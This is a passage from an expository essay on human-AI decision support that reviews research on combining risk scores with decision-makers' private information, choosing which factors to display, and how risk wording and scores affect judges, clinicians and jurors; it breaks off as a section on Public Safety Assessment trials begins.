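A score isn't enough when the decision-maker's private information is about the model's inputs. Suppose 10% of an office's cases have a bad outcome, so the odds are 1 to 9. Two factors help to predict it, but the staff have time to check only one of them in each case. Either factor, if recorded, multiplies the odds by 4, while a factor that nobody checked leaves them unchanged. A case with one recorded factor therefore has odds of 4 to 9, which gives a score of 31%.

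A worker then learns that this month's records of factor 1 are worthless because a contractor filled in that box without checking. The risk for a case scored on factor 1 goes back to 10%, while the risk for a case scored on factor 2 stays at 31%.

| What the screen shows | The worker's best estimate |
|---|---|
| 31%, because of factor 1 | 10% |
| 31%, because of factor 2 | 31% |
| 31% | about 20%, if both kinds are equally common |

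The worker who sees only the score knows that half of these cases are overrated but can't tell which half.

Suppose a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold for acting is 25%. Take 200 cases with a score of 31%, half scored that way because of factor 1 and half because of factor 2. About 41 will have the outcome, 10 in the factor 1 group and 31 in the factor 2 group. A worker who knows about the bad records and can see the factors acts only on the factor 2 cases, with 69 false alarms and 10 misses. Counting each miss as 3, the total loss is 99. A worker who knows about the bad records but sees only the score estimates the risk at about 20% in every case, acts on none and misses all 41, for a loss of 123. A worker who doesn't know about the bad records acts on all 200, for a loss of 159.

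The factors reduce the loss by about a fifth in this example. They would make no difference if the threshold were 5% or 50%, because the worker would treat both groups the same way with or without the factors. Private information about an input matters only if it moves some cases across the threshold.

A supporter of the single number could reply that the office should delete factor 1 from the model and recalculate the scores. That is better when a whole month's records are bad and someone can rerun the model the same day. It is less practical when the only person who knows about the problem is one patient's doctor, as with the brief episode of diabetes in the first section.

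### Counting the same fact twice

Now suppose the office's records are fine. The worker opens the file of a case scored at 31%, sees factor 1 in it, and decides the risk must be higher than the score. Multiplying the odds by 4 again makes them 16 to 9, or 64%. This is far too high, because the score already includes factor 1.

But if the score came from factor 2 and the worker discovered factor 1 on a home visit, the worker should multiply again, and 64% is the right answer (assuming the two factors are independent given the outcome). A worker who knows about factor 1 and sees only "31%" needs the name of the recorded factor to tell whether to stay at 31% or go up to 64%.

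The doctor and the model can make the same mistake. If both flag a patient because of the same shadow on the same x-ray, the second flag adds no information and the probability is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent will put it at 83.1%.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues work out how much harm it does, using what they call the overlap coefficient, which is the share of the model's information that the person already has. Suppose a doctor is estimating some quantity from nine equally reliable measurements, and general knowledge about patients is worth one more. The model reports the average of five measurements. The doctor knows how many measurements each source has and weights them accordingly, but assumes that none of them are the same. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

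| Measurements the doctor already had | Average squared error, compared with the doctor alone |
|---|---|
| None of the model's five | 33% lower |
| Three of the five | 7% lower |
| Four of the five | 2% higher |
| All five | 11% higher |

In the last row, the doctor learns nothing new from the model's report and ends up with a worse estimate than before, because five of the nine measurements now count twice. A doctor who knew about the overlap could ignore the report in that case.

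A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as models improve, as long as they draw on the same information, because a stronger model picks up facts the person already knows and facts they don't in the same proportions. With a moderate overlap, a weak model makes the person's decisions worse and a strong one makes them better. With a high overlap, either the person or the model alone always does better than the person using the model. These results assume that people never learn to allow for the overlap.

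There is evidence that experts do make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz studied radiologists who had AI predictions, in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and didn't allow for the correlation between the two. The first error makes the AI's prediction count for too little, and the second makes it count for too much. The errors could cancel out on average, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel in a particular case. The working paper concludes that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

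### Why averaging goes wrong

Someone with two estimates of the same thing may simply take a point between them. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naive advice weighting when the person uses the same weight in every case:

**final estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × model's estimate**

But w stays the same whether or not the person knows something useful about the case. Suppose a shop manager forecasts sales with the help of a model that uses prices and the season. Without the model, the manager misreads those data and guesses 10 units too low. The manager also knows that a festival next weekend will add 20 units, but the model has no information about festivals.

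| | Ordinary weekend | Festival weekend |
|---|---|---|
| Model's forecast | 100 | 100 |
| Manager's own forecast | 90 | 110 |
| Halfway between them | 95 | 105 |
| Best forecast | 100 | 120 |

On the ordinary weekend the manager should use the model's forecast unchanged. On the festival weekend the best forecast is 120, which is higher than either estimate, so no average of the two can reach it. The manager should add 20 to the model's 100 for the festival. Changing the weight doesn't help much, because a manager who relies more on the model does better on ordinary weekends and worse on festival weekends, and the two errors always add up to 20.

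The best answer can lie outside the range between the two estimates because they contain different information. In the more extreme example of the two medical flags, each flag alone implies a 6.5% chance of disease, so the average is also 6.5%, but both flags together imply 83.1%.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. As hypothesized, they tended to give the algorithm's predictions a fixed weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

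The second experiment added what the paper calls feature transparency. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this just means telling users which inputs the algorithm considers. Prediction error fell by 25%. The third experiment was meant to stop people from averaging at all by having them use their private information only to decide how far to move from the algorithm's number. Error fell by 34%.

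This is probably the best evidence that people with private information need more than a number, but the participants learned only which variables the model used. They got no explanation of each prediction, and the algorithm could remain a black box. Knowing the variables is enough for the shop manager, who only has to know that the model uses prices and ignores festivals. The worker with the bad records already knows that the model uses both factors and needs to know which one raised the score in this case. The experiments therefore support a plain list of the model's inputs, which is easy to provide, but they don't test factor contributions like the ones the Colorado screeners saw.

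*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, an earlier study, helps explain why the third experiment worked. It compares asking people for a complete forecast with asking them only how much their private information should change the model's forecast. The study proves that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate forecasts if people are inconsistent, and makes no difference if they are perfectly consistent. The advantage grows with the random error people make in using the public data, which is the error Dawes found in experts, and shrinks with the random error they make in using their private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

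The special issue's editors describe a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American chain of car-parts shops, where staff could adjust the forecasts that went into an inventory algorithm. Profits rose by 4.92% on average. The adjustments helped most for high-margin parts, parts from large suppliers and parts with little sales history. The last result makes sense, because the algorithm had few past sales of those parts to learn from.

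### When calibration isn't enough

A calibrated score is right on average, but the person using it may still have no sensible way to combine it with their own judgement. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider people who follow a natural rule: if you would treat one patient, you should also treat any other patient about whom both you and the model are at least as confident. They prove that in some situations everyone who follows this rule makes worse decisions than they could, even though the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a good guide on average.

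The proof starts with a small example in which six combinations of confidence are equally common. The table illustrates this example with risks of 10% and 70%.

| Doctor's confidence that the patient is ill | Model's score 30% | Model's score 40% | Model's score 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | never occurs | never occurs |
| Medium | 10% | 70% | never occurs |
| High | 70% | 10% | 70% |

The model is calibrated, since the risks in each column average to the score at the top. The doctor's confidence is also a good guide, because the average risk rises from 10% to 40% to 50% as the doctor becomes more confident. Suppose treatment is worthwhile when the risk is above 50%. At a score of 40%, the doctor should treat the patient if moderately confident but not if highly confident. Hardly anyone would guess that, and a doctor who follows the natural rule of treating more readily when more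 confident will get at least one of the six combinations wrong.

This happens because the model is calibrated across all of the doctor's patients but not within each level of the doctor's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating it separately at each level. The 40% would then become 70% when the doctor is moderately confident and 10% when the doctor is highly confident, and the doctor could safely follow the number. They want the model to have human-alignment, which means that the true risk never falls when either the person or the model becomes more confident. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) proves that perfect alignment also lets people learn more efficiently how best to use their own confidence together with the model's.

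Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez checked the theory against 15,063 existing predictions by 471 Americans. The participants dated paintings, spotted sarcasm, recognised cities and guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. They recorded their confidence before and after seeing the model's. On all four tasks they did better with the model's confidence than without it. With paintings, the AUC was 0.73 for people alone, 0.82 for people with the model and 0.87 for the model alone. People with the model beat the model alone only at recognising cities, the task on which their confidence and the model's were best aligned. This is weak evidence that alignment helps, since the four tasks differ in many other ways. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call for an experiment to test whether alignment improves decisions on a single task, and ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution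 until then.

The theorem is a problem for an ordinary calibrated score, but it doesn't show that people need factors, because the proposed solution is a different number. But that solution requires the doctor to record a judgement before seeing the score, and the hospital needs enough past cases at every level of confidence to recalibrate the model. It also reduces everything the doctor knows to a word like "high". A doctor who is unsure because of a vague impression would get the same corrected score as one who is unsure because the file contains another patient's test results.

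### Fact-checkers who trusted their own evidence too much

Showing factors won't help if people's main mistake is to trust themselves too much. In the August 2026 version of their paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky report an experiment in which online participants judged whether statements were true. With each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. GPT-4o was a leading AI model when the experiment took place in mid-2024.

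Fact-checking was fairly close to the case in which the odds can simply be multiplied. When participants worked without the AI, the correlation between their estimates and the AI's was only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones. Multiplying the odds would therefore have counted little information twice, so a probability should have been nearly all participants needed from the AI.

When the AI was confident, participants who saw its estimate were still less accurate than if they had just followed it. Agarwal and colleagues compared the participants' answers with the best possible combination of their own estimates and the AI's, and found that mistakes in combining the two caused at least 7.7% of the wrong answers. The participants gave the AI's estimate about the right weight but gave too much weight to their own evidence. The radiology study had attributed the same kind of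 error to too little confidence in the AI. Participants also made less effort when the AI was confident, though this did little harm to the quality of their own evidence.

When people had to make every decision, they were still significantly more accurate with the AI's estimate than without it. A simplified estimate with only three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", worked about as well as the exact probability. In an experiment with loan specialists, Hoong found that a simplified signal led to better decisions than the exact risk score. So in some settings people may need less information than a score gives.

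Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. The best arrangement would still give people a substantial share of the statements, though far fewer than before. It would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all. This estimate combines the new model's predictions with the accuracy of the original participants, who had no special training. For this task, the private information of an ordinary person with a search engine now adds very little accuracy.

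That doesn't hold for every job, because a stronger model can learn more from the same records but can't use information that nobody recorded. A fact-checker using a search engine finds information that a model could also get, but a social worker on a home visit may see something that isn't in any database.

### What college advisers knew

An institution can test whether its staff have useful private information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* proposes looking at cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart because their recorded facts are the same. If experts' judgements still help predict which of these cases will have the outcome, the experts must be using information the algorithm lacks.

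*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to college advisers at Georgia State University. In a randomised trial there, 520 students had received a new programme of intensive advising and 517 had received ordinary advice. Advisers in the programme could see a prediction of each student's academic risk, reviewed students' degree plans, and met them regularly. After four years, students in the programme had earned about 6 more credits and their grade averages were 0.16 points higher. After six years, their graduation rate was 7% higher. Ten other institutions ran the same trial, and none found a significant benefit.

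The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show whether the advisers' knowledge, the risk predictions or the extra attention made the difference. Schechtman and colleagues therefore used the advisers' records of 5,269 meetings. After each meeting, the adviser had noted which of 20 possible steps they had taken, such as telling the student to change their schedule or see an instructor. The researchers tested whether these steps were related to students' later grades or to whether students stayed enrolled, after accounting for the facts an algorithm could have used. Five kinds of step were, and from this the researchers estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly "expertly targeted", meaning that the advisers had used private information to choose the right students.

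Passing the test is necessary for expert targeting but doesn't establish it. If an adviser sent students to see their instructors at random and the visits improved their grades, the visits would be related to later grades even though the adviser had used no private information. The researchers prove that data like theirs can't rule this out. They also lacked the risk predictions that the advisers had seen at the time, and had to rely on the students' recorded characteristics instead.

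The advisers' 1,888 comments make the expert explanation more believable. They mention students' money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, much of which a university database wouldn't contain.

Some of what the decision-maker knows and the model does not may still overlap with the score. Suppose a student failed two courses last term while caring for a sick parent, and the failures raised the student's risk score. An adviser who hears about the parent and raises the estimate further may be counting the same trouble twice. If the parent has since recovered, the failures are probably a worse guide to next term than they would be for another student, and the adviser should lower the estimate instead. But the adviser has to know that the failures raised the score. If it rose because the student had stopped registering for classes, the parent's recovery may not be much reassurance.

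## How many factors people can use, and which ones to show

Even when factors help, a screen can't show them all. The child-welfare model in Colorado had over 400, and screeners had five to ten minutes for each case. Designers can either show the same few factors every time or pick different ones for each case.

*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, which Yifan Guo and Jann Spiess of Stanford published in April 2026, treats this as a mathematical problem. An algorithm has every recorded fact about a case and may show the reader at most k of them. The reader guesses the rest, then decides. The designer and the reader both want a good decision, so the only question is which facts to show. Guo and Spiess take k as given, so their model doesn't determine how many facts a busy person can use.

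The algorithm can only pick facts from the record, so it can't invent any. Guo and Spiess see this as an advantage over summaries written by a language model. A designer could even have a language model pick the facts, and the only risk would be a poor selection.

In Guo and Spiess's model, a fact is worth showing if it corrects what the reader would otherwise have guessed. These facts aren't always the ones with the largest factor contributions. In a secure hospital, for example, staff already assume past violence, so listing it would take up a place without telling them anything new.

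### Readers who ask why a fact is on the screen

A naive reader takes the displayed values at face value and guesses the rest from what is normal in such cases. A sophisticated reader also asks why the algorithm picked these facts and not others. If I is the set of facts shown, the two readers estimate the hidden facts as follows:

- **Naive: P(hidden facts | values of the facts in I)**
- **Sophisticated: P(hidden facts | values of the facts in I, and the algorithm chose I)**

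Suppose a tool has 100 yes-or-no facts about each person and room to show 10. Each fact is true of 20% of people, and the facts are unrelated. The tool goes down the list in a fixed order and shows the first 10 that are true, reaching the tenth about halfway down. A naive reader gives each of the other 90 facts a 20% chance of being true. A sophisticated reader who knows the rule can infer that about 40 of them are false, because any true fact above the last one shown would also have been shown.

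The table gives each reader's approximate total error, calculated with Guo and Spiess's formulas. The error for each fact is the squared difference between the reader's probability and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false).

| What the tool shows | Naive reader | Sophisticated reader |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| The same 10 facts for everyone | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| The first 10 true facts | 9.6 | 8.0 |

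Picking facts to suit the person cuts the naive reader's error by a third, and the sophisticated reader gains a little more.

### Designing for the wrong reader

If readers were sophisticated enough, a designer could also use the choice of which fact to show as a code. Suppose a case has a minor item worth 0 or 1 and a major item worth 0 or 9, all four combinations are equally common, and the screen has room for one item. The tool shows the minor item when the total is odd and the major item when it is even. A reader who knows the code can always work out the hidden item. For example, if the screen shows "minor item: 1", the major item must be 0, because the total is odd.

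A naive reader who sees only the minor item guesses 4.5 for the major one and is wrong by 4.5 every time. This reader's average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the tool always showed the major item, and the gap grows without limit as the major item gets larger. Designing the display for naive readers can be just as bad when the readers are sophisticated, because it may give up everything they could have decoded.

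No hospital would give its doctors a code like this, but a designer who assumes perfectly rational readers can end up with one. Guo and Spiess also prove that finding the best design for such readers is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large instance in a reasonable time. This is true even if all the facts are yes-or-no and the screen shows only one. A sophisticated reader interprets a displayed fact in light of all the other cases in which the algorithm would have shown it, so the designer has to decide what to show in every case at once. For a naive reader, the designer can take each case separately and try every possible set of facts.

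Real readers seem to be somewhere in between, but closer to naive than they should be. In a laboratory experiment described in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, one player chose which attributes to disclose to another. Players who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected the other player to be suspicious of whatever they left out, but the other players did not become more suspicious. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), recent experiments support "insufficient skepticism" about selection, not a complete lack of it. In these games, someone is trying to influence the reader. A doctor has less reason to be suspicious of a hospital's own software, and may think even less about what it left out.

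Designing for naive readers therefore seems safer. In theory, a sophisticated reader never does worse than a naive one with the same display.

### Picking facts one at a time

Trying every set soon becomes impractical. With 43 facts and room for three, there are about 13,000 possible displays for each case. With room for ten, there are about 2.7 billion. Guo and Spiess therefore use a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each step without looking ahead:

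1. Start with an empty screen.
2. For each remaining fact, calculate how much showing it would reduce a naive reader's error in this case.
3. Add the fact that reduces the error most.
4. Repeat until the screen has k facts or no remaining fact would help.

The method must be able to stop early because a true fact can make a naive reader's guess worse. Suppose a machine has fault A, fault B or neither, all equally likely. A reader who has seen nothing gives each fault a one in three chance. If the machine has neither fault and the screen shows "no fault A", the reader raises the chance of fault B to one in two, which is further from the truth. The total squared error over the two faults rises from 0.22 to 0.25.

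Showing both "no fault A" and "no fault B" would eliminate the error. But the greedy method never selects both, because showing either fact alone increases the error.

### 1,521 homes

Guo and Spiess tried the method on survey data about 1,521 homes in and around Minneapolis and St Paul. Each home had 44 recorded characteristics, including the owner's estimate of its price. Simulated readers were shown some of the characteristics, but never the price, and estimated the rest with a formula based on the average of every characteristic and how they were all related. Errors about the price made up half of the loss and errors about everything else the other half, with the scale set so that showing nothing gave a loss of 1.

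| Characteristics shown | Same list for every home | Most unusual for this home | Greedy choice for this home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Showing ten characteristics chosen for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing a fixed list of ten, and did better than showing all 43. With no limit on the number of characteristics and the option to stop early, the greedy method showed a median of 25, and the loss fell to 0.13.

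According to Guo and Spiess, a reader can do better with less information because characteristics only weakly related to the price add noise to the reader's estimate. But the greedy method also had the advantage of using each home's actual price, which a real tool wouldn't have, to decide what to show. If a home was worth more than its characteristics suggested, the method could show the large floor area and leave out the poor condition, moving the reader's guess towards the right price.

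A real tool could only estimate the price, and a reader who used all 43 characteristics properly would reach the same estimate. So the exercise doesn't show that people are better off with ten facts than with 43, and it probably exaggerates the advantage over a fixed list too.

The comparison between the fixed list and the most unusual characteristics is more trustworthy, because neither used the price of the particular home. The fixed list did better at every length Guo and Spiess report, from one to ten characteristics. A characteristic can be very unusual and still have little to do with anything else about the home.

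Overlap between facts also matters. When Guo and Spiess ranked characteristics by how informative each was on its own, the top five were floor area, bathrooms, total rooms, bedrooms and number of floors, which are largely measures of size. Showing these five gave a loss of 0.63. Showing five chosen to account for overlap reduced the loss to 0.47. The credit model that listed two overlapping facts about the age of an applicant's accounts wasted a place on its list in the same way.

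Guo and Spiess also simulated sophisticated readers for displays of up to three characteristics. When three characteristics were chosen greedily, these readers did slightly worse than naive ones on the real homes (0.26 against 0.25), but better on artificial homes generated from the formula. Asking why a characteristic was shown helps only if the reader has an accurate idea of what else could have been shown.

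### Factors that people would have to learn

Unlike the simulated home buyers, who knew exactly how much each characteristic mattered, a doctor may badly misjudge the importance of a test result. In *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025) ask when an algorithm should show people a factor they don't yet understand. Their example is the weather app, which usually shows humidity because people know how to read it, although the dew point better indicates how uncomfortable the air will feel.

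In their model, the outcome is a weighted sum of independent test results, all on a common scale. Let a be a test's true weight and h the weight the doctor gives it. Leaving the test out adds a² to the doctor's expected squared error, and including it adds (a − h)². So the algorithm should show the test only when:

**(a − h)² < a²**

If a is positive, this means that h has to be between 0 and 2a. A doctor who gives a test exactly twice its proper weight does no better with it than without it, and a doctor who gives it more than that does worse. Noti and colleagues give an example with three tests:

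| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error if left out | Error if shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.0900 | 0.2500 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |

Showing the doctor only tests 2 and 3 gives the lowest total error, 0.0925. Adding test 1 raises the error to 0.2525, which is worse than showing the doctor nothing (0.14), even though test 1 is the most informative of the three.

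The best choice of tests to show can change if the doctor learns. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight by using it once. If the algorithm shows all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for everyone after that. If it keeps showing only tests 2 and 3, the error is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for each later one, because the doctor never learns to use test 1. By the third patient, showing all three tests has the lower total error.

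Noti and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always do as well as possible by showing the same set of factors every time, rather than starting with familiar factors and moving to harder ones later. The doctor will make the same mistakes while learning to use test 1 whenever they start, so waiting only delays the benefit. The best set includes more informative factors when the designer cares more about future patients or when the doctor learns faster. In an emergency, it makes sense to show the factors the doctor already knows how to use.

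This result assumes that people get closer to the true weights each time they use a factor, which Noti and colleagues didn't test on anyone. A doctor may find out within days whether a diagnosis of infection was right, but a judge who detains a defendant never finds out what the defendant would have done if released. Without that feedback, there may be no later improvement to make up for the early mistakes, and the simple rule about h and 2a is the better guide.

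The model also has no option to show a test together with its correct weight, as a point score does. Showing the weight might fix the doctor's mistake without hiding the most informative test. Hiding that test also raises an ethical problem. Noti and colleagues acknowledge that their model provides no way to tell simplifying a problem for someone from manipulating them. They worry more about this when the algorithm's choice leads a doctor to order costly or invasive tests that are less informative than the alternatives.

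### What physicians did with unusual features

The sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues shows how experts react to highlighted factors. The 25 physicians had finished their residencies and were training in intensive care. Over a video call, each talked through treatment decisions for the same four complicated patients, whose data came from real hospital records. Each physician saw three of the study's seven AI displays, one for each of three patients, and had no display for the fourth.

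One display compared the patient with the 100 most similar past patients. It listed up to three features typical of that group, and the features that set the patient apart. For a woman in her sixties, it flagged a history of heart valve disease as unusual. Valve disease is a reason to be careful with intravenous fluids, a standard treatment for sepsis, but according to her notes, a recent heart scan showed no current valve disease.

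Four of the five physicians who saw the flag spent extra time on the conflicting evidence. They concluded that the valve disease had resolved and that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without an AI display for this patient gave her more than a litre. The flag therefore led to bolder treatment, although at face value it was a reason for caution.

Sivaraman and colleagues observed no influence from the typical features. Guo and Spiess's model would predict this, since a reader already assumes that a case is typical in most ways. But unusual features did badly in the housing exercise and seemed useful in this study, probably because the simulated readers had only the characteristics on the screen, while the physicians had the rest of the record and could check whether the flagged feature mattered. A highlighted factor can prompt an expert with access to the full file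 to look again, so it may be worth showing even if it turns out to be irrelevant.

Prompts can also push people towards an action. For another patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and 9 gave them. Only one of the six physicians who saw no display considered diuretics.

The study had only five or six decisions for each combination of patient and display. If two of the five physicians who saw the valve disease flag happened to favour giving more fluid anyway, the result would look much weaker. The finding that typical features had no effect rests on equally few decisions, and on what physicians said aloud, so the researchers could have missed an influence nobody mentioned. They also chose patients with unusual records, which gave the unusual features the best chance to matter.

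The study didn't measure whether any display improved decisions, and the extra fluid might have helped or harmed the woman. The study also didn't vary how many features the display flagged, so it can't show how many a physician can use.

The physicians were clear that they wanted to see unusual features after they had formed their own impression of the patient. One whose display flagged an abnormal heart rate would have started with the usual treatment and thought harder about the heart rate only if the patient wasn't improving.

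## What happens to decisions in courts and child protection when the format changes

The sepsis displays seemed to change what physicians did, but nobody measured whether the changes would have helped patients. Experiments in courts and child protection have larger samples, and a few followed what happened to real people afterwards. Most compare something simpler than two sets of factors, such as two wordings of the same number, or a score with no score.

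### The same risk in different words

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, found that many forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decide differently when the same risk of violence is written as a frequency instead of a percentage. When clinicians read another expert's estimate that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would become violent, 41% refused to discharge the patient. When they read that the patient had a 20% chance of becoming violent, 21% refused. Slovic, Peters and colleagues, in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, attribute the gap to the images each wording brings to mind. The percentage made clinicians think of one person who probably wouldn't hurt anyone, and the frequency made them think of "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

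Clinicians also gave lower estimates when the form they filled in offered finer steps among the small probabilities, even after instruction in how to make such judgements. The percentages a hospital collects from its staff therefore depend partly on the design of its form.

The effect of frequencies may be limited to certain workplaces. Monahan, Heilbrun and Silver (2002), in *Communicating Violence Risk*, surveyed 226 psychologists with an interest in forensic work. Frequencies and vivid descriptions of the violence both made the psychologists more cautious, but only if they worked in forensic facilities.

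Later studies of court staff found no effect of wording. In *Pretrial risk assessment, risk communication, and racial bias*, 246 people who work on bail cases read about a defendant and recommended release with or without conditions. The researchers varied whether the risk appeared as a percentage or a frequency, and whether it described the chance of success or of failure. Neither change affected the recommendations. If about half the participants saw each number format, the study would almost certainly have detected a gap as large as 41% versus 21%, but it could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points.

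Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye (2025), in *Risk Perception and Risk Communication*, tested a different change with 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence attorneys. Some saw a single probability of 30%, 40% or 50%, and others saw a range from 30% to 50%. The format made no difference to their decisions either. Participants interpreted the figures subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky, so the same 40% could alarm one person and reassure another. These differences between readers may well matter more than the wording.

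Seeing a score can still change how people judge risk. In *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing*, judges, attorneys and probation officers from four Pennsylvania counties rated how likely six offenders were to reoffend. They then saw each offender's statistical score in one of three formats, along with the corresponding risk of rearrest within three years, and rated the offenders again. Their ratings fell significantly, which suggests that they had at first overestimated the risk, at least compared with the statistics.

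The study of 246 court staff also varied the defendant's race and risk level, which together did affect decisions. Participants were more likely to attach conditions to release when the risk was high than when it was low, but only if the defendant was White. If that happens in real courts, a low score helps a Black defendant less than a White one, however the court words it. But only about 60 people saw each combination of race and risk level, so the finding needs repeating.

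### Labels and interventions without a number

Clinicians prefer reports that list a person's risk factors and what to do about them. Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, tested a similar format on 155 people who had served as jurors in criminal trials. Each participant read one version of expert testimony about an imaginary defendant. Some versions gave an estimated rate of reoffending, one gave only the label "medium risk", and one described only the interventions the defendant needed.

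Jurors who saw only the label or only the interventions severely overestimated how likely the man was to be violent. Those who saw a rate gave lower estimates, and adding visual aids or examples of how common reoffending is made no further difference. This is direct evidence that people read too much into categories. It also shows a drawback of the reports that clinicians prefer. An expert may list treatments to show that the risk is manageable, but a juror may conclude that anyone who needs so much treatment must be dangerous.

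The jurors' sentencing and release decisions didn't differ between formats, but this doesn't show that the misunderstanding was harmless. The study had at least four formats, so fewer than 40 people saw each on average. A study of that size can detect a severe overestimate and still miss a real difference in sentencing.

*Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers* (Hilton, Harris and colleagues, 2005) came closer to testing whether people who already have the facts also need a number. Sixty experienced forensic clinicians each read about two patients, one with a relatively high risk of violence and one with a low risk, and decided how secure each placement should be. The researchers varied how much of the case history the clinicians saw and whether they saw a statement of how likely the patient was to reoffend violently. Clinicians who saw the statement distinguished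 most clearly between the two patients. Those who saw neither the statement nor the relevant history tended to choose tight security or declined to decide.

This supports adding a probability to the case history, as Dawes would have expected. But the test somewhat favored the probability, because if a statistical instrument determined which patient counted as riskier, clinicians who saw its estimate had already seen part of the answer.

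### When a score changes how much risk matters

A risk score is meant to change a judge's decision by changing the judge's estimate of the risk. It can also make the judge care more about risk and less about everything else, such as the harm of jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. An experiment that only compares decisions with and without a score can't show which effect changed the decisions.

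Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested separately how a model's risk estimate affects people's predictions of risk and their decisions. They recruited 2,140 members of the public online. About half considered criminal defendants awaiting trial, and the rest considered applicants for government home-improvement loans. In each group, some participants saw the model's estimate and others didn't. A quarter of the participants predicted each person's risk, and the other three quarters decided whether to detain the defendant or refuse the loan. No participant did both, because predicting risk would itself have made them think about it.

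For each defendant, the average prediction then served as an estimate of the risk that the deciders perceived. Green and Chen calculated it separately for people who had seen the score and people who hadn't, and fitted a formula of this form (leaving out terms for differences between participants and cases):

**log-odds of detention = a + b × perceived risk + c × score shown + d × perceived risk × score shown**

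"Score shown" is 1 for participants who saw the score and 0 for the others. If the score affected only people's estimates of risk, c and d would both be zero. A positive c means people who see the score are harsher at every level of perceived risk, and a positive d means their harshness rises faster with perceived risk.

In loan decisions, the score made people harsher at every level of risk, and they gave out 8.3% less aid than they would have if the score had only improved their predictions. In decisions about defendants, the score made people more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%.

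Greater sensitivity to risk can widen the racial gap in detention even if no one treats the races differently. In an invented example, decision-makers who don't see a risk score detain 30% of lower-risk defendants and 50% of higher-risk ones. With the score, they detain 25% and 55%. The higher-risk group includes 40% of White defendants and 60% of Black defendants, perhaps because of how police make arrests.

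| | White defendants detained | Black defendants detained | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 38% | 42% | 4 points |
| With the score | 37% | 43% | 6 points |

The real increase was much smaller than in this example. The estimate also depends on simulations and on the assumption that the participants who made decisions perceived the same risks as those who made predictions. All of them were amateurs with no real defendant in front of them. Green and Chen reply that judges share many of the public's biases, which is a good reason to test judges but doesn't tell us how large the effect on judges would be.

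*Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) describes an experiment in which 340 judges each sentenced one imaginary defendant to probation, jail or prison. The cases differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the judge saw a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to lock up the affluent defendant and more likely to lock up the poor one.

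The study's explanation is that the assessment turned judges' attention from blame to future crime. Judges may see a defendant's poverty as a reason for mercy when they are thinking about blame, but as a danger sign when they are thinking about future crime. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure what judges were thinking, and Green and Chen point out that it couldn't separate a change in the weight judges gave to risk from a change in their estimates of it.

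A list of risk factors might have the same effect, since every item on it draws attention to risk. It could be worse for the poor defendant if the list includes "unemployed" or "unstable housing". Neither experiment tested this.

### Judges who saw the Public Safety Assessment

Two randomised trials have tested showing judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in real bail cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. Imai and colleagues analysed the Utah trial described earlier. The table compares judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations, which the researchers could calculate even when the judge didn't see them.

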